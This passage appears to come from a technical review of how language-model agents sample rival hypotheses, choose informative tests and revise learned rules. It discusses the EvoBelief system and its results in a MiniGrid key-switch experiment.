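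The groups can also be used to choose the most useful test. If the vote shares are treated as probabilities, trying the blue key would reduce the uncertainty by 0.69 nats on average, because half of the samples predict success and half predict failure. Trying the red key again would reduce it by only 0.43, since another failure might be another jam. Trying the hammer would reduce it by 0.33.

Several studies sample rules this way to find the right one rather than to measure doubt. *Hypothesis Search* (2023) has a model propose several rules in words, turns them into programs and runs the programs on the known examples. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) ranks proposed rules by the model's stated confidence or, where a program can apply them, by their errors on the examples. Both methods could supply the groups for an entropy score, because a program shows exactly what a rule predicts.

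*Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2024) found that independently sampled rules often repeat one another in different words. Raising the temperature made the rules more varied and more accurate up to a point, after which the text began to break down. Agreement may therefore mean only that the model did not think of an alternative, even when the evidence leaves several open. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) reports that models often propose a plausible rule but cannot apply it reliably. If rules are grouped by their predictions and the same model works out those predictions, its mistakes could put identical rules into different groups and inflate the disagreement score. Using a program or simulator to work out the predictions is safer.

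### Testing rules against observations

An agent can also choose between rules by checking them against what happens in the environment. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a list of rules outside the language model. Every rule has the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y happens". Before each action, the system predicts the result. If the prediction is wrong, it proposes one or more rules that would explain what happened.

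A new rule cannot guide the agent's work on the task until it has passed further tests. These can come from ordinary actions or from experiments, for which the system sets in advance what would count for or against the rule. The event that suggested the rule is never enough for the system to accept it, and the rule also needs enough support from different episodes, different objects and separate tests. When a counterexample appears, the system first narrows the rule to the conditions that its evidence still supports. If too little support remains, the rule loses its influence but stays on the list. If repeated counterexamples leave it with no support, the system retires it.

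In one household task, an agent without learned rules tried to cool a mug while standing far from the fridge. It predicted success, read "Nothing happens", and did not recover before reaching its limit of 50 decisions. EvoBelief had learned from tasks with bread and lettuce that cooling works only at the open fridge, so it went to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions.

The most relevant test uses MiniGrid, a grid world in which an agent must unlock a door and reach a box. In each series of 40 episodes, the blue key opens the door for the first 20 and the green key for the rest, without the agent being told of the change. Two of the test's three versions add unusual conditions, such as a box that the agent can lift only when the door is shut. The table shows the percentage of episodes that agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 solved before and after the switch. WorldEvolver is an earlier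 system that also updates its knowledge after wrong predictions.

| System | Box needs a shut door | Door needs a second push | No unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned rules | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 48 → 50 |
| WorldEvolver | 0 → 0 | 7 → 17 | 20 → 27 |
| EvoBelief | 62 → 95 | 78 → 82 | 83 → 78 |

EvoBelief's success was about the same or higher after the switch. The figures before the switch include the early episodes, when the agent was still experimenting, which probably explains the large rise in the first column. When the blue key stopped working, the failures led the agent to drop the old rule and run new experiments, from which it learned a rule about the green key. Without active experiments, the important rules never gained enough support, and success stayed at the level of an agent with no learned rules.

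The comparison with the other systems provides less evidence about outdated beliefs. The agent without learned rules had no rule about the blue key to give up, and its success hardly changed at the switch. The first two versions also used the series on which the researchers had developed the system, although on three new series EvoBelief still solved 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for the agent without learned rules. Comparing EvoBelief with a system that learned rules but could not retire them would better measure the value of revision.

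The keys in these tests did not jam at random, so a failure was much more informative than in the chest example. A key that jams 20% of the time has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten uses, even if the rule never changes. Wang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that random environments call for statistical tests instead of simple counts. The calculation at the start of this section is one such test, since it weighs each failure by how likely a jam was. A system using it could suspend the rule about the red key after three failures in a row, when a change becomes more likely than not. Under the old rule, three attempts in a row would all jam only 0.8% of the time.

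Unlike sampling, testing also uses up the agent's steps and can require actions that are too expensive or dangerous to try. For such actions, the researchers suggest explicit risk limits or human approval. Sampling could reduce the number of experiments by generating rival rules and identifying the test that would best distinguish between them. In the example with four explanations, the system would try the blue key before using the red one again.
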